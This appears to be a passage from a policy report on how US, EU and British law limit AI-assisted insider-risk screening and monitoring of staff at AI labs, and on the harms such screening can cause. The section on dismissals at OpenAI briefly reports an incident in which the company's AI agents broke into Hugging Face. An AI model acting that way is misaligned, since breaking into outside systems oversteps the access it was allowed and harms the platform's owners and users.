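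Courts have not settled how far the act applies to AI-compiled profiles. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold, which makes hiring software. The *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. complaint* alleges that the company used social media, location data and online activity to build profiles that applicants cannot review or dispute. The applicants say Eightfold used these profiles to score each candidate's likelihood of success from 0 to 5. They need to prove only that Eightfold produced consumer reports without following the rules, not that the scores were biased. Eightfold denies the allegations and argues that its scores are not consumer reports. A judge heard its motion to dismiss on 4 August and had not ruled by early September, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

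Fox Rothschild thinks the applicants' case is stronger the more a tool generates judgements about a person instead of organising facts such as job titles and dates. A vendor's "insider risk score" would clearly be a judgement. Damages for a wilful violation are $100 to $1,000, according to the National Law Review. One violation for each of 2,000 staff would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, which a frontier lab could easily afford. The lab would probably worry more about having to show the report to a suspected spy.

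California's stricter law on investigative reports makes that problem worse. An employer must disclose the nature and scope of an outside investigator's inquiry, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Just Security quotes Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, who told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". The article suggests that the government do the sensitive checks and that Congress override the state's procedures for a few defined AI jobs. An override would help investigators, but would also make it harder for an innocent applicant to discover that someone had confused them with a stranger.

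California also restricts what employers can look up. Most can't ask about criminal records until they have made a job offer. They can use credit reports only for certain jobs, including jobs with access to trade secrets.

### Foreign staff and export controls

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination based on national origin. It also bars neutral-looking tests that disproportionately exclude one group, unless the employer can show the test is job-related and necessary. Another federal law generally bars employers from preferring US citizens to recent permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. That law does not protect people on temporary work visas in the same way, but Title VII still covers them.

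Software can break these rules without anyone intending it. The Justice Department fined an IT company nearly $10,000 for AI-written job adverts that excluded US citizens, according to Epstein Becker Green. In a far larger case, *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants allege that Workday's screening software, which many big employers use, discriminates by race, age and disability. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In June 2026 she allowed most of the latest complaint to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's civil-rights law may cover software designed and run in the state even when the job is elsewhere. She also allowed a claim that the tools penalised employment gaps caused by medical leave, which would make a gap a proxy for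 disability.

An insider-risk tool could use proxies for national origin in the same way. Long trips to China, messages in Chinese and relatives abroad are common among Chinese-born researchers, though long stays in China were also among the warning signs in Ding's case. A lab would face less legal risk if it asked everyone in a sensitive job about contacts with foreign officials and undisclosed businesses, and excluded language and birthplace from the tool's scoring.

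Export-control law sometimes requires an employer to treat foreign staff differently. Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. This "deemed export" may need a government licence. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum, so a Chinese citizen with a green card can work on the same files as an American.

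AI models complicate export controls because their answers can contain controlled information that isn't stored in any file. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those in the United States, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Just Security reports that Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and blocked its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June but could impose similar ones on another model.

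Companies that handle controlled technology usually manage deemed exports with a technology control plan. The plan sets out who may see which material and how the company protects that material physically and electronically, screens and trains staff, and checks that the plan works. Just Security recommends that labs adopt such plans and log the prompts staff give to the labs' models and the responses.

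Screening cannot replace a licence where the law requires one. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while waiting for a decision. Exceptions let nationals of partner countries work with some technology without a licence, but no comparable exception exists for Chinese nationals. Under the stricter rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A lab may therefore have to exclude a Chinese researcher from tests of whether a model can help design weapons, even if an AI tool rates that person as highly trustworthy. These restrictions do not justify a general refusal to hire Chinese researchers.

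### Monitoring staff

Federal wiretap law makes it a crime to intercept calls, conversations or electronic messages, but allows it if one party consents. Employers usually get that consent through a signed policy or a notice at login. California allows a confidential conversation to be recorded only if everyone in it consents. An employer using an AI tool to record calls with outsiders in California would need their consent as well as the employee's.

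The Stored Communications Act protects messages stored by a service. It exempts the service's provider, so a lab can use a language model to read email and chats stored on the lab's own systems. The lab generally can't use a password saved on a work laptop to open an engineer's personal email account. If staff plan a theft on private accounts, as prosecutors say Alfozan did with his wife's chatbot account, lawful monitoring will often miss it.

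Labour law limits what an employer may look for. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees when they act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It does not cover managers or independent contractors. An employer can break the law by spying on protected activity or by giving staff the impression that it is doing so. A model instructed to find "disgruntled" employees could easily flag a group chat about pay, so a lab would need to narrow the instruction to conduct such as unexplained copying. Separate whistleblower laws protect some staff.

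In New York, private employers that monitor email, phone calls or internet use must notify new staff in writing, obtain their acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. The rule exempts processes that only maintain or protect computer systems and do not target an individual's messages. A spam filter would qualify, but a tool that scores named employees probably would not. The notice can be general, so a lab doesn't have to reveal which behaviour triggers an alert.

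### Automated decisions

State and city laws add duties when software helps decide someone's employment. The table gives the main ones for a lab.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California civil-rights regulations | In force since October 2025 | Discrimination law covers tools that make or help make employment decisions; agencies can consider whether anyone tested for bias |
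| California privacy-agency regulations | Take effect on 1 January 2027 | Notice, and a chance to opt out unless an exception applies, when a tool replaces human judgement in a significant decision |
| California SB 947 | Signed on 30 September 2026; applies from 1 July 2027 | Human checks on discipline and dismissal |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | In force since January 2026 | Notice when AI contributes to hiring, discipline or dismissal; no discriminatory results |
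| Colorado SB 26-189 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Notice and disclosure for important decisions; replaces a stricter law that never took effect |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Notice and a bias audit for tools used in hiring or promotion |

Some details remain unsettled. Illinois withdrew its draft rules on the content of notices in June, and Colorado took comments on its own draft rules until 26 October.

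SB 947 matters most for decisions about existing staff. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as one of a group of union-backed laws signed by California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone based only on an automated system. If the employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation. The employer may not use a result that the person can't corroborate. It must also give the employee a notice, and the employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

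An analyst who sees only a risk score could not meet that standard. The law is less restrictive about quick, reversible suspensions of access, which make sense after an unexplained flag. It excludes "identity and access management tools" from its definition of an automated system, and does not define discipline. A lab could argue that blocking a file transfer for an hour is neither an automated employment decision nor discipline. That argument would weaken if the block lasted for months or ended the engineer's project. The law also exempts systems that a company reasonably needs to comply with a federal law or contract for national-security products, but only for the work that the federal law or contract covers.

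An early draft of California's law would have banned tools for predicting employees' behaviour, including their likelihood of misconduct, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026). The bill still restricted predictive analysis in June, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). The signed law contains no general ban on such tools, so an employer may still use AI to predict who will steal, subject to the other rules.

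The federal government has tried to weaken state AI laws, with little effect on employers so far. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge them, and the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's original act. The state replaced that act in May 2026, but the suit is still pending. In March, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens". The most comprehensive bill, a bipartisan discussion draft from June, would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but would still let them regulate AI in employment. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lab has to follow state AI laws unless Congress or a court overturns them.

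The table applies federal law and the main state rules to the four kinds of screening.

| Screening | Generally allowed | Allowed with conditions | Barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background check | Identity checks; the lab's own searches of public sources | Outside reports, with consent and a chance to dispute them; criminal and credit checks within state limits | Rejecting people for their national origin; preferring citizens when no law or contract requires it |
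| Psychometric tests and lie detection | Integrity tests and non-clinical personality questionnaires | Clinical tests after a job offer or for a proven business need; a polygraph after a specific loss | Routine polygraph or voice-stress screening by a private lab; clinical tests before an offer; AI that infers employees' emotions, in California from January 2027 |
| Continuous vetting | The lab's own repeated searches of public sources | Repeated reports from a data company, with permission that covers them | Acting on a routine outside report without first giving the person a copy |
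| Behaviour monitoring | Reading logs and messages on company systems under a clear policy | Monitoring in New York, with written notice; dismissal based mainly on an AI flag in California, with human corroboration from July 2027 | Opening private accounts without permission; spying on protected collective activity |

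## What does European and British law allow?

A lab that follows the EU's code of practice for AI models has to run background checks on people with access to its unreleased models. EU privacy law limits what those checks may cover, and the EU's AI Act regulates the use of AI in them. Unlike most American employers, a European employer needs a legal basis to handle any information about staff, and has to show that a less intrusive method would not work. Britain kept most of the EU's data protection law after it left.

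### What the Code of Practice asks for

The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, but does not list the measures. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more specific. A developer that signs the relevant chapter agrees to define which attackers, including insiders, its security should stop. It also agrees to run "background checks on employees and contractors" who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. An administrator who grants permissions therefore needs a check even if they never open a weight file. The developer must also carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing" to confirm that its defences against insiders work.

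The code doesn't list what a background check should include or define integrity testing. The stated aim of the testing is to test the lab's defences, so a staged request to bypass an approval seems to fit better than a personality questionnaire. A lab can carry out both measures without AI, or replace either with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the substitute in its report to the EU's AI Office. The code also doesn't specify how capable an insider the lab must plan for, which leaves room for exclusions like Anthropic's.

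Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the personnel measures. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that go far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

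The AI Act itself applies to Meta as much as to the others. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and fine developers that breach the Act up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A lab doesn't break the law just by skipping a background check, but it would have to convince the Commission that its security was adequate without one.

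### What the AI Act bans

Since February 2025 the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer emotions at work. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. A lab therefore can't use software to detect stress in an engineer's voice, even if the software is accurate.

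The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, but Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) notes that the Commission reads it narrowly and that a tool to detect burnout or depression would still be illegal. The Commission's guidelines also limit "safety" to protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify. The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes how a person types but not the words they write. The ban therefore doesn't stop a lab from measuring an engineer's anger from the text of their messages.

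A separate ban covers AI that relies solely on a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The law firm Freshfields discusses this ban under predictive policing, and it is uncertain how far the ban applies to an employer protecting its own property. A tool that predicted theft from personality scores alone would run the greatest risk of breaching it.

### Is a security tool "high-risk"?

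The Act classes AI that employers use to select or monitor workers as high-risk, which makes it legal but heavily regulated. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* lists the main duties. The table applies them to an insider-risk tool and adds the Act's rules on informing staff.

| Duty | What a lab would have to do |
|---|---|
| Risk management and data governance | Look for foreseeable errors, such as flagging people who write in a second language |
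| Documentation and record-keeping | Describe how the tool works and keep logs of its use |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | State how accurate it is; protect it against tricks such as instructions planted in messages |
| Human oversight | Give a trained person the power to overrule it |
| Information for staff | Tell workers and their representatives before using it; explain its part in a serious decision to anyone who asks |

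A lab that builds its own tool takes on the developer's duties as well as the user's. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment. The delay doesn't affect the bans.

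Whether a security tool counts as high-risk depends on two paragraphs of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The first counts "employee risk profiling" as monitoring of behaviour, which makes it high-risk. The second excludes systems that an employer uses "purely and exclusively" for purposes such as protecting property and company assets. An insider-risk score profiles employees and is also used to protect company assets.

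The most natural way to reconcile them is to look at how the lab uses the result. Software that blocks an unexplained transfer of weights protects an asset and reveals little about the person. Ranking engineers by how likely they are to betray the company evaluates people, and the ranking no longer serves only security once a manager uses it to decide who keeps a job. To claim the exemption, a lab would have to keep the scores out of promotion and dismissal decisions. That would be hard to sustain, because labs usually want to identify a thief in order to remove them.

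The exemption for protecting assets also appears only in the part on existing staff. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that combines an applicant's employment records, finances and online activity into a risk score. It classes the tool as high-risk even though a person reviews the file. A tool that only confirms a qualification against an official register is not classed as high-risk. The Act has a general exemption for minor tasks, but Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, points out that it does not cover systems that profile people, including background checks with risk scores.

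The guidelines will not bind courts, and the wording may change. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all screening, with or without AI. An employer needs one of six legal bases to use personal information. Consent rarely works, because it must be freely given, and an engineer who fears losing access to the weights can't easily refuse. Legal obligation, another of the six, is also doubtful. The AI Act requires adequate security but doesn't clearly require anyone to read staff messages, and the code of practice that mentions background checks is voluntary.

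Most labs would have to rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis for screening. The lab must identify its interest, show that it needs the information to protect that interest, and weigh that need against the effect on staff. Protecting frontier weights is a strong interest, so the argument would mostly be about whether the lab needs the information. If limits on copying the weights would stop the same theft, the lab will struggle to justify reading everyone's messages. A year of office chat will usually include information about health, politics, religion and union membership, and the lab needs a further justification to use any of it.

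Article 10 of the GDPR allows a private employer to use criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. The code of practice is not such a law. In France, a private employer can ask to see the shortest version of a person's record if the job justifies it, but generally can't keep a copy. That version lists mainly prison sentences of more than two years. A background check that complies with EU and French rules may therefore reveal much less than an American one.

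Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. It may still apply when a person signs off every result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. An outside company produced that score, but the same reasoning could cover a security team that suspends nearly everyone who scores above a certain number.

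Before starting intrusive monitoring, the employer must also write an impact assessment that sets out the risks to staff and how it will reduce them. If the remaining risk is high, the employer must consult the regulator.

The GDPR lets countries add their own employment rules, and some give employees a say through works councils. In Germany, the elected works council must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. In France, the employer must wait for the council's opinion but doesn't need its agreement. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend new AI tools because it had begun using them before the consultation ended.

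### How judges weigh surveillance against privacy

Two decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, which also covers Britain, help show the legal limits. In the first, *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company told a sales engineer to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. It banned private use, recorded his messages for about a week, and dismissed him after producing a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée.

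The court found, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania had failed to protect his privacy. He knew about the ban, but the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him in advance that it might read his messages. They also hadn't properly examined whether the company had a good reason to read them or could have used a less intrusive method. Under the judgment, national courts should consider how much the employer read, for how long, how many people saw it and what happened to the employee. An employer needs a stronger reason to read messages than to record when someone sent them.

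In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the court accepted, by 14 votes to 3, an employer's use of hidden cameras. A supermarket manager had noticed stock losses that rose to nearly €25,000 a month. He put up visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones over the checkouts, and didn't tell staff about the hidden ones. Within ten days the footage showed employees stealing, and the company dismissed 14 people. The court accepted the hidden cameras because the losses were large, several people seemed to be involved, the cameras covered an area open to the public, and a warning might have defeated the purpose. But it said a slight suspicion of theft would not justify hidden cameras.

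The Spanish manager was investigating known thefts, whereas a lab that scores everyone has no such event to cite. It could argue that a theft of weights would cause enormous loss, and a court might treat that as an important factor. But neither judgment supports secretly reading a whole workforce's messages without a specific suspicion.

### Britain

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers in 2023. It tells employers to explain the monitoring, choose the least intrusive method and, unless there is a good reason not to, seek the views of staff or their representatives. Consent is usually an unsuitable basis for monitoring, according to the guidance. Employers should monitor staff secretly only in exceptional cases, with senior management's authorisation, as part of a specific investigation into suspected crime or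 gross misconduct. They should stop when the investigation ends.

Britain has since become more permissive about automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main privacy provisions took effect in February 2026, an employer can rely on most of the usual legal bases to let a machine make a serious decision about someone. The employer must tell the person, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human review if they ask. The older, stricter limits still apply if the decision relies even partly on sensitive information such as health or political opinions. A tool that locks accounts because of what people write in chat could easily fall under those limits.

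The 2025 Act also recognises preventing crime as a legitimate interest. An employer relying on it need not balance it against the effect on staff, but must still show that the processing is necessary. This may help a lab worried about theft, but a lab that relies on it can't let an AI tool make serious decisions by itself.

For most jobs, a private lab may request only a basic criminal-record check. It shows some cautions and any unspent convictions, which are those the law doesn't yet treat as too old to disclose. A fraud conviction with a two-year prison sentence normally stops appearing on the check four years after the sentence ends. The check also misses most convictions abroad. More detailed checks are available only for listed occupations, such as work with children, and AI research is not on the list. It is a crime for employers to get round this limit by making applicants request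 their own police files.

### A lab with offices in London and Paris

Suppose a lab has 300 staff in London and 60 in Paris, and 40 of the 360 have access to the raw weights. Its security team wants a language model to read every work message and give each person a daily risk score. This plan would probably be unlawful in Paris and hard to defend legally in London, because it covers the content of everyone's messages, indefinitely and without suspicion, including those of the 320 people who could not copy the weights.

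A narrower version would log file transfers by the 40 people with access. If nobody could explain someone's transfer, the model would search that person's work messages from the surrounding days for a reason, such as a manager's request. It would show the relevant passages to an analyst and give no score. The lab would write an impact assessment, tell staff how the system works and delete messages that turned out to be irrelevant.

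| | London | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Reading work messages | Legal for purposes such as detecting crime, if the lab makes reasonable efforts to tell users | Legal if necessary and proportionate, after telling each employee; generally not messages marked "personal" |
| Consulting staff | The regulator recommends it | Compulsory before launch, because the office has at least 50 employees |
| Letting the model suspend someone for months | Restricted, because messages often contain sensitive information | Barred unless one of the GDPR's narrow exceptions applies |
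| AI Act | Doesn't apply to a tool whose results the lab uses only in Britain | Bans apply now; high-risk duties from December 2027, unless the tool counts as purely protecting assets |

The last entry for Paris would still apply if the lab ran the whole system from London, because the AI Act also covers tools outside the EU if someone uses their results inside it. The lab also couldn't have the model judge from recorded calls in Paris whether a speaker sounded nervous.

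The French protection for personal messages creates a loophole, because a thief can mark messages "personal" too. The lab's security team couldn't simply open them, but French courts have let employers obtain an order for a bailiff to do so when there is good reason to suspect serious wrongdoing. An unexplained copy of the weights might be such a reason.

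## What harm can screening do?

Screening that complies with all these laws can still harm the people it wrongly flags. It also changes how everyone else behaves and gives the people who run it a lot of power over their colleagues.

### Does monitoring make conduct worse?

Some evidence suggests that monitoring staff can encourage the misconduct it is meant to discourage. *Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them admitted more often to things like stealing equipment or working slowly on purpose. That could be because employers monitor more closely where staff already misbehave, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 200 employees. They told half of them that software would monitor their work, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored group cheated more. According to Fortune (2022),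 the researchers' explanation is that people under surveillance shift responsibility for their conduct onto whoever is watching them.

The average effect of monitoring workers is small. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 samples of workers. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.09 with misconduct, 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction, and almost none with performance. Suppose a company monitors half its staff, and half of all staff break some rule in a year. With a correlation of 0.09, about 54.5 per cent of the monitored staff would break one, compared with 45.5 per cent of the others.

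Most of this research concerns petty misconduct. Monitoring seems unlikely to turn an honest engineer into a spy, but it could plausibly make a resentful one more careless about where they keep a copy of the weights.

The best reply to concerns about harm is that monitoring sometimes deters theft. *Cleaning House* (2015), by Pierce, Snow and McAfee, studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect suspicious patterns in waiters' transactions. Theft that the software could identify fell by about 22 per cent. *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment at a call centre that paid staff bonuses for obtaining charity pledges and deducted any pledges it could not confirm. The company told callers about fewer unconfirmed pledges than it had found, so its monitoring looked weaker than it was. Cheating rose, although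 a substantial number of callers did not cheat more. Callers' responses were related to how well they thought the company treated them.

The restaurant software searched the company's own records for a particular kind of theft. The closest equivalent at a lab would be a system that checks transfers of weights, not one that reads everyone's messages for signs of disloyalty.

### Suspicion of foreign researchers

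The US Justice Department's China Initiative shows what can happen when a search for spies focuses on one country. It ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and was meant to counter economic espionage. By December 2021, journalists at MIT Technology Review had identified 77 cases against 148 people, of whom 130 were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Many of the rest were abroad or awaiting trial rather than acquitted.

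The initiative did catch at least one real spy. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aviation secrets. But many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions, and several collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after a jury failed to agree on a verdict. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. In 2024 an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, nearly five years after his arrest.

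The effects reached scientists whom nobody had accused. In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities. About 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped run the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Having thought about leaving also doesn't mean that someone will leave. Even so, a lab would struggle if even a fraction of that proportion of its staff left.

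Most leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

Suppose 400 of the 2,000 people with access to a lab's weights come from China, and thieves are ten times as common among them as among the rest. If the lab has two thieves, an average of 1.4 will be in that group. If the lab excluded all 400, it would remove about 399 innocent people and still have an average of 0.6 thieves.

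Screening would be fairer if a lab applied the same rules to everyone with the same access and judged people by their conduct, but the China Initiative shows that this isn't enough. Grant applicants of every background had to disclose outside affiliations, and failing to do so is a form of conduct. Critics argued that the unfairness came from whose paperwork investigators chose to examine. A lab would therefore have to check everyone in a sensitive role equally thoroughly, including Americans with no foreign ties. It would also have to tell staff clearly what to disclose and let them correct an omission before treating it as deceit.

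### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information. It later alleged a pattern of misconduct without giving details, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

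The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, dispute this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him only verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

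Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

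Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and neither mentions an AI screening tool. But such a tool might flag the conduct that the researchers describe. One person was in frequent contact with an outside organisation, another removed details from documents before sending them out, and a third opened an executive's email. The access logs would look much the same whether these people were leaking secrets or doing their jobs. An investigator would need to know what their managers had approved and, in Wang's case, whether the IT department had received her request.

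In their letter, the dismissed researchers argue that the dismissals have made other staff afraid to raise concerns or work with outside evaluators, because nobody knows which rules apply. This is their own assessment, not a survey of the staff who stayed. If they are right, the harm extends beyond morale to security, because a lab needs its staff to report security failures.

### What whistleblower law protects

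California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds whistleblower protection for frontier AI employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports of a substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An older state law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of any law, including SB 53.

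The table combines the two laws, drawing on LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute.

| Who the employee tells | Safety staff reporting a catastrophic risk | Any employee reporting a breach of the law |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Protected | Protected |
| A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Protected | Protected |
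| California's Office of Emergency Services | Not listed | Protected |
| A journalist or the public | Not explicitly protected | Not explicitly protected |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | Not listed | Not listed |

Contractors generally have no protection under either law. LawAI also points out that SB 53 does not explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify a whistleblower, so tracing a leak is not clearly illegal in itself, though punishing someone for a protected report is illegal.

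A lab may find it hard to trace leaks without also identifying whistleblowers. For example, it might use a tool like OpenAI's leak-tracing version of ChatGPT to find out who gave a document to a newspaper, and discover that another employee sent the same document to the attorney general. If the lab then dismisses that employee, and the employee shows that the report contributed to the decision, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

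Tracing internal reports is even riskier. SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff a way to report dangers anonymously. A lab that used a language model to compare an anonymous report with its staff's writing styles would defeat the purpose of that channel, and a court might decide that the lab had not provided a "reasonable" process. The state can fine a lab only up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, though an employee can also sue.

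Labs can fairly reply that they have to investigate leaks, and that not every leaker is exposing wrongdoing. Software that watches only the weight files also threatens whistleblowers much less than software that watches documents. A whistleblower may need to show a regulator an internal memo or a test result, but hardly ever needs to copy the model.

### Who controls the screening?

The people who run a screening system can also use it to serve their own interests. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, asked the bank's security team to identify the author of an anonymous letter about an executive he had recruited. The team failed, and British regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 over the attempt. A model that can search every employee's messages might have identified the author within hours.

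Security questioning can also turn into a test of loyalty to management. Silicon UK reported that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner, who later argued for security clearances at AI labs, had warned the board in a memo that OpenAI's defences against foreign theft were inadequate. The official reason for dismissing him was mainly that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers. By his account, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, the company also questioned him about his team's "loyalty" and told him that it would have given him only a warning if not for the memo. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

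Screening can penalize dissent. In 1954 a US panel found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer loyal but still recommended against restoring his clearance, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. In 2022, long after his death, the Energy Department annulled the decision to deny him clearance. A lab that asked an AI tool to rate "commitment to the company" could likewise remove the people most willing to object to a dangerous project.

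Senior managers may meanwhile escape scrutiny themselves, because a security team that reports to the chief executive can't easily investigate the chief executive.

### The theft of America's clearance files

Screening can also help the spies it is meant to stop, because they can steal the information it collects. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most federal background investigations, discovered that intruders had stolen records on 21.5 million people from its vetting databases. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and the other 1.8 million were non-applicants, mostly the applicants' spouses or partners. The intruders also took about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.

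American officials blamed China. An AI lab's files would cover far fewer people, but they might be easier for a spy to use, because a list of staff ranked by insider risk is close to a list of candidates for recruitment. If the system also stored a language model's summary of each person's troubles, a thief wouldn't need to read the full files.

A lab need not keep most of this information. It could record that someone passed a check and delete the evidence, or let an outside company hold it. But an outside company can also suffer a breach, and an employee who wants to appeal needs the evidence kept until the appeal is over.

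### Do the safeguards work?

Researchers have studied openness with staff more than any other safeguard. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that staff had better attitudes when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively, but stress rose whatever form the monitoring took. Explaining the reasons for heavy monitoring may not help. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes a 2017 study in which the usual justifications did not make an employer that monitored staff heavily seem more ethical to prospective applicants.

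Fair treatment looks more promising. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, an article by Thiel on the same research, recommends that leaders treat staff fairly and avoid presenting monitoring as a way to punish them. The team found that monitored employees who felt fairly treated were less likely to lose their sense of responsibility. A right of appeal should help staff feel fairly treated, and it can also correct mistakes like those in the clearance system's statements of reasons.

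Human review is a weaker safeguard against the tool's errors than it sounds. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. Reviewers at a lab would do better if they had to find their own evidence before restricting anyone's access, and if their managers did not penalise them for overruling the tool.

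There is little direct evidence on keeping screening separate from management. The security team could report to a board committee, with a rule that no executive can order a search about their own critics. Staley's case is a good reason for such a rule, but it doesn't prove that a board would enforce it.

Deleting files has a more predictable benefit, because deleted files can't be stolen. The stolen American records included investigations going back to at least 2000, so a shorter retention period would have protected many people who had left government long before.

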